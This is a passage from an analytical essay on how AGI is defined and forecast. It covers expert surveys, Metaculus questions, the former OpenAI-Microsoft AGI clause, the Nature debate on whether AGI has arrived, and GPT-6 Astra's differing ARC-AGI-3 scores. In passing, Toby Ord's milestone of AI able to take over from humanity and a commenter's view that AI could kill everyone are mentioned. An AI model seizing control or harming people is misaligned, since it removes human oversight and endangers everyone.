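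The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates and some cautions. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2042 estimate predates the models of 2025 and 2026. The response rate was 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

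*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey by a different team, uses an easier standard. It defines human-level machine intelligence as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median date was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022 for "every task". The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but lowering the requirement from all tasks to 90% seems to have made no difference, while replacing "tasks" with "occupations" added at least 56 years each time. Respondents may be reacting more to the general picture a question brings to mind than to its stated threshold.

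Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to the two wordings, partly because news reports nearly always quote the earlier date. His combined median for the 2023 survey is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from choosing the wording that suits them. But if respondents understood the two questions differently, the combined date doesn't answer either one.

### Metaculus and its lists of tests

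Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events, avoids phrases like "every task" by listing particular tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind used for the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of questions about what an ambiguous word refers to
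- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play

A second question, about the first "general" AI, has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

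On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weaker AGI question and October 2032 for the stronger one, each from more than 1,700 forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on criteria like these have dropped from about fifty years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

Each question resolves only when a system has passed every test, so the most outdated test can strongly affect the resolution date. Language models have scored well above the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics since 2023, but on a strict reading they fail that test because developers train them on much of the internet, which almost certainly contains more than ten SAT exams. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so somebody will have to decide what counts as an equivalent test.

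Under the stronger question, software that could do every remote job in the world would still not count as AGI if no robot it controlled could build the car. The 2032 date is therefore partly a forecast about robotics, and it needs adjusting before it is used to estimate when office work will change.

### Letting a panel decide

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asks its panel of experts to forecast when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

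Those years are easy to misread because they are conditional. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and an even chance of coming by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

A panel vote gives a trial-based forecast the definite, visible outcome it needs. Panellists can also use their judgement in unexpected cases, such as when a system does everything the definition is meant to require but fails an obsolete test.

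The definition of AGI is still vague, because each panellist decides what counts. Suppose they were voting on the office systems from the earlier example, and their personal thresholds for AGI were spread evenly from 70% to 99% of tasks. In 2030, when the best system does 75%, about 17% of them say AGI exists. In 2031, when it does 90%, 69% say so, and the question resolves. In effect, a majority vote adopts the median panellist's threshold, here about 85%, without anyone having to state it.

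That threshold can move. Familiarity might make the panellists harder to impress. If their thresholds run from 85% to 99% by 2031, only 36% agree that year and the vote passes in 2032. The result also depends on who is still on the panel and how often it votes. A panellist who is sure AGI will exist in 2031 but expects colleagues not to agree until 2035 has to forecast 2035, since the question is about the panel's opinion.

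A small poll gives an idea of how much forecasts depend on who is asked and how AGI is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. If the respondents' later views match these answers, most of them will believe by about 2031 that AGI exists. That is nearly twenty years before the institute's conditional median, though the poll is small and its definition is much easier to meet.

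### The last 1%

The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud, which is a useful landmark from a distance but much less useful up close. He would rather forecast when AI will be capable of changing civilisation dramatically. For example, it might be able to take over from humanity, or have doubled the global rate of technological progress.

A critic objected that these milestones are just as vague, and that people could argue for years about whether AI had reached them. Ord agrees that they are vague but says he knows of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He mainly wants to know how long people have left to influence how AI turns out, for example by working out how to align it with human interests.

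His example is the question of when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The answer depends on how hard the last 1% is, and some of those jobs may stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Suppose everyone agrees that by 2035 AI will be able to do every remote job except those reserved for people. If reserved jobs make up 0.5% of the total, the answer is 2035, but if they make up 1.5%, the answer is never, unless the rules change. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely has to give a 50% chance by 2035 and still only 50% by 2135, even though the two futures are almost identical.

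Forecasters also have to convert the 99% date into the date of the important event, which adds uncertainty. If the two uncertainties are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the 99% date has a spread of five years and the lag from it to the event has a spread of three, the total is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 years, so the extra step adds little. If the lag has a spread of ten years, the total is 11.2, and asking a precise question has helped very little. The lag might even be negative. A commenter on AI Impacts' post about the 2023 results thinks AI could kill everyone before it meets either of the survey's definitions, in which case both dates would come too late to serve as a warning.

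A less obvious problem with vague questions is that nobody can score the answers. A forecaster who predicts "dramatic changes" by 2035 can claim afterwards to have been roughly right in a wide range of futures. Sarma and colleagues say the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

Ord's objection is strongest against thresholds near 100%, such as "99% of remote jobs". "Half of remote jobs" is just as precise, and a handful of jobs reserved for humans would barely change when it is reached. That threshold may come too early to mark the change Ord cares about, but people could check the forecast for it and use what they learned to improve the forecast for the later one.

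### More than one date

Some forecasters would ask when AI will reach several lower levels of capability, in what order and how far apart. AI Impacts already does part of this by asking about 39 tasks. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These forecasts can be checked long before anyone has to decide whether AI can do "every task".

Capability and use can have separate dates too. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance by 2034. It also gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. A reader can accept one forecast and reject the other, but can't do this with answers to the all-occupations question if respondents mixed capability and use without saying so.

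*How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues used three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 instead of a single threshold. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public estimated how likely each scenario was and how fast the economy would grow under it. Even in the fastest scenario, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore remains when everyone assumes the same level of progress.

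The fullest version is a curve that gives a date for each threshold. A forecaster might put the median date at 2030 for AI that can do half of today's remote jobs, 2034 for 90% and 2045 for 99%. These are three values of *T*(*θ*) in the notation used earlier, and readers can choose the one that suits their purpose. The curve also shows that this forecaster expects going from 90% to 99% to take eleven years, which a single date of 2045 would not show. Since a higher threshold can't have an earlier date, answers in an impossible order are easy to spot, like those for tasks and occupations.

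Forecasting a curve is more work for respondents, who already give three numbers for every milestone in AI Impacts' surveys. It also requires an agreed list of jobs and a way to check what share of them AI can do.

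## Contracts and public claims that AGI has arrived

People can answer a survey without agreeing on what AGI means, because nothing happens to them if they are wrong. But until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to determine whether AGI existed, because their partnership included terms under which Microsoft would lose rights once it did.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, uses the companies' announcements to trace the clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's mission statement, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and Willison says a contract needs something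 more concrete.

The contract also needs a yes-or-no answer, because Microsoft would either have the right to sell OpenAI's next model or not. Some terms can depend on a graded measure. For example, a royalty could fall by a tenth each time AI took over another tenth of office tasks, so a small measurement error would cost little money. A licence is harder to divide, and with a single cut-off, a small disagreement about capability can decide whether a company keeps all of it.

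According to Willison, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had signed a 2023 agreement defining AGI in terms of profit. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported wording required only that a system be able to generate the profit, so someone would have had to predict what it could earn. Profit also depends on competition. A company with no rivals might make $100 billion from software that does one job well, while a fully general system that five companies sell at cost would never qualify.

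According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The worry was reasonable, since a declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in it.

New terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Three things depended on AGI:

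- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not OpenAI declared AGI, so it would have lost less from a declaration than before. The panel could review a declaration only after OpenAI made one. This protected Microsoft against a false declaration, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make, but the panel could do nothing about a late one. The announcement didn't give the contract's definition of AGI or name the panellists.

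In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the definition of AGI and the process hadn't changed. Two months later, the companies replaced them with dates. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Willison both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The immediate reason was reportedly OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, so the change is weak evidence of how close either company thought AGI was.

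OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder reported. He and his chief scientist aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they plan to define what that means when the time comes. This leaves the same gap in the definition as the 2019 contract did.

In late 2025, a forecaster might have tied a question about AGI to the panel's verdict, which looked like a definite and visible outcome. Since April 2026, there has been no reason to expect a verdict. Unless the forecaster cancels the question, every future year will count as a failure, whatever AI can do.

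### A claim that general intelligence is already here

In early 2026, Nature published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. According to Johnson's description for the University of California, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and they don't require a system to think the way people do.

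They propose no single test. Instead they sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that a person who had reached them would certainly count as generally intelligent. In a March 2025 Turing test that Johnson cites, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

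*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the commentary by Chen and colleagues as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. This is a legitimate way to use a vague word, just as we can call Yul Brynner bald without knowing where baldness begins. But their argument succeeds only if current models are clear cases rather than borderline ones. Aguilera Briones found that only one of five families of definition supported a similar claim, which gives some reason to doubt that they are.

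Much of Chen and colleagues' argument is that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. They respond to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

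In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains what the models do without invoking intelligence. He would accept AGI only on evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for. Such evidence is hard to imagine, since a program's design and training account, in some sense, for everything it does. A forecaster who adopted this standard might therefore never record a success.

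In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues more moderately that behaviour can't be the whole test, because a big enough table of stored answers could give all the right replies with no intelligence at all. He also counts how something came about as part of the evidence. A shopper can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but not if they know that people have been making convincing imitations. Tech Policy Press says the disagreement is about functionalism, the theory that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. More test results won't change the mind of someone who rejects that theory.

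Other critics dispute that AGI has arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that high test scores are poor evidence of such competence because companies train models on the tests or on similar material. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how trustworthy news sources were. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

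Better systems could overcome this objection, and some of the evidence for it is getting old. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on economic studies from 2023 to 2025, and weak economic effects may only mean that firms are slow to adopt AI. They also play down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. Since then, OpenAI has said that its GPT-6 Astra model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. That problem isn't obscure. Still, success in mathematics doesn't show that a model copes well with a muddled request from a client.

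Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out an inconsistency in the argument. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but call it bias when critics include tasks that need a body. That is close to changing the list of tasks after seeing which ones the system fails.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence but can't do most paid work. A forecaster can therefore accept everything Chen and colleagues say and still record a failure under Davidson's definition, which requires AI to be able to do virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost than a human.

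### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, people began to claim that one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The test puts a system into unfamiliar games with no instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports the full results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% score depended on an adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, and Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software.

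With the software that ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

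Astra does better at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without the adapter. Memory affects its performance here far more than the effort setting does.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large gain. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare Astra with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

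A forecaster who defined AGI as scoring 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness would have to record both a success and a failure for 2026.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra did very well on efficiency with the adapter, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the test can't show that Astra could learn any skill, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done.

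ARC Prize intends each version of its test to measure what AI still can't do as well as people, and it is now considering what the next version should cover. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means passing any one version can't settle whether AGI exists.

Company leaders were less cautious. When asked about AGI early in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a graded answer, "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Later, at Astra's launch, he predicted how others would use the word, saying that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

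On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he gave no definition. Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra's training. Huang had made the same claim in March to an interviewer who described AGI as AI that could build a technology company worth over $1 billion. *We've achieved AGI, says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he explained his answer by saying the interviewer "didn't say forever". He put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

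Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the Nature commentary, responded to both. On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for years. He said the key question was how robust that ability is, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks. He suggested testing Astra on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on in 2024. To his knowledge, no AI had yet managed any of them. Three days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus and Brundage wrote the list themselves, but well before Astra existed, so they can't have chosen the tasks to exclude this model.

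At the end of October, it was still unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). The launch announcement does give scores on other tests of such work, with 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on a test of computer use. Without human scores for comparison, these results don't show whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, but they leave considerable doubt that it does.

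### Averaging a verdict with a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has read all this and is unsure which definition to use. She gives 30% weight to definitions that AI has already met, such as Chen and colleagues', and 70% to a stricter one. For the stricter one, she uses the simplest version of Davidson's model, which gives a 2.6% chance by 2036. Her overall probability of AGI by 2036 is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.026 = 0.318$$

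or about 32%. Thirty of those 32 points are a verdict on how to use a word, and fewer than two are about anything that might happen in the next ten years.

The total therefore depends too heavily on what she thinks "AGI" means. If she came to think the stricter kind of AGI twice as likely, the total would rise only to 34%. If an essay on the meaning of "intelligence" persuaded her to raise her first weight from 30% to 40%, it would rise to 42%. The total also hardly changes with the date, from 30% for the end of 2027 to 32% for the end of 2036. A government that read only the 30% figure might prepare for a sudden change next year, though she gives the stricter kind of AGI a 0.3% chance of arriving by then.

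Reporting the two parts separately would be clearer: "I give 30% weight to definitions that current systems already meet, and on the stricter definition I give AGI a 2.6% chance by 2036." Readers can then ignore whichever part uses a definition they don't care about. The second part can also be scored in 2036, while scoring the combined 32% would first require someone to decide what "AGI" means.

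### Late and mistaken entries

The failure update has a similar weakness, because it treats every recorded result as correct. Suppose a forecaster begins 2027 with two hypotheses that she finds equally likely. On one, AGI is near and has a 20% chance of arriving each year. On the other, it is far off and has a 0.5% chance. A system meets her definition in 2027, but experts argue about it until 2032, and meanwhile she records five failures. The probability that AGI is near becomes

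$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5 + 0.995^5} \approx 25\%$$

If she had recorded the success in 2027, her forecast would have risen from 50% to 98%. Instead it has halved, during the years when she most needed it to be accurate. If she enters the success in 2032, the forecast will jump to 93%, so most of the harm from the delay comes before the correction.

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, five false failures would barely change the yearly chance of AGI. They would distort the forecast more if the forecaster combined several models and gave more weight to those that best predicted the failures, as Davidson does in his combined estimate.

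A false success does more harm than a false failure. If the forecaster wrongly records 2027 as a success, her probability that AGI is near rises to 98% instead of falling to 45%. If she then uses the same two hypotheses for a stricter definition of AGI, it takes 17 years of failures to bring the probability back to 50%. If she treats the question as closed, she stops recording results.

No simple rule avoids both errors. Waiting until nobody objects will produce late entries, since some critics, such as Vannacci, have standards that may never be met. Accepting a company's word will produce false ones, since OpenAI and Nvidia both gain from a yes. Keeping a separate record for each definition works better. The entries for 2026 might look like this:

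| Definition of AGI | Entry for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' general intelligence | Success, in that year or earlier |
| ARC Prize's ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person | Failure, on the evidence so far |
| OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" | Blank, for lack of evidence |
| Verification by the OpenAI and Microsoft panel | Cancelled in April |
| Davidson's virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost | Failure |

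The first entry can't be more exact, because Chen and colleagues reject any sharp threshold and so give no year for crossing it. For the third, a blank is better than a failure, since a failure would lower the estimate based on tests that nobody has published. But a blank still loses information, because experts seldom argue over whether a system is AGI unless it is fairly close, and a record of successes, failures and blanks can't show that closeness.
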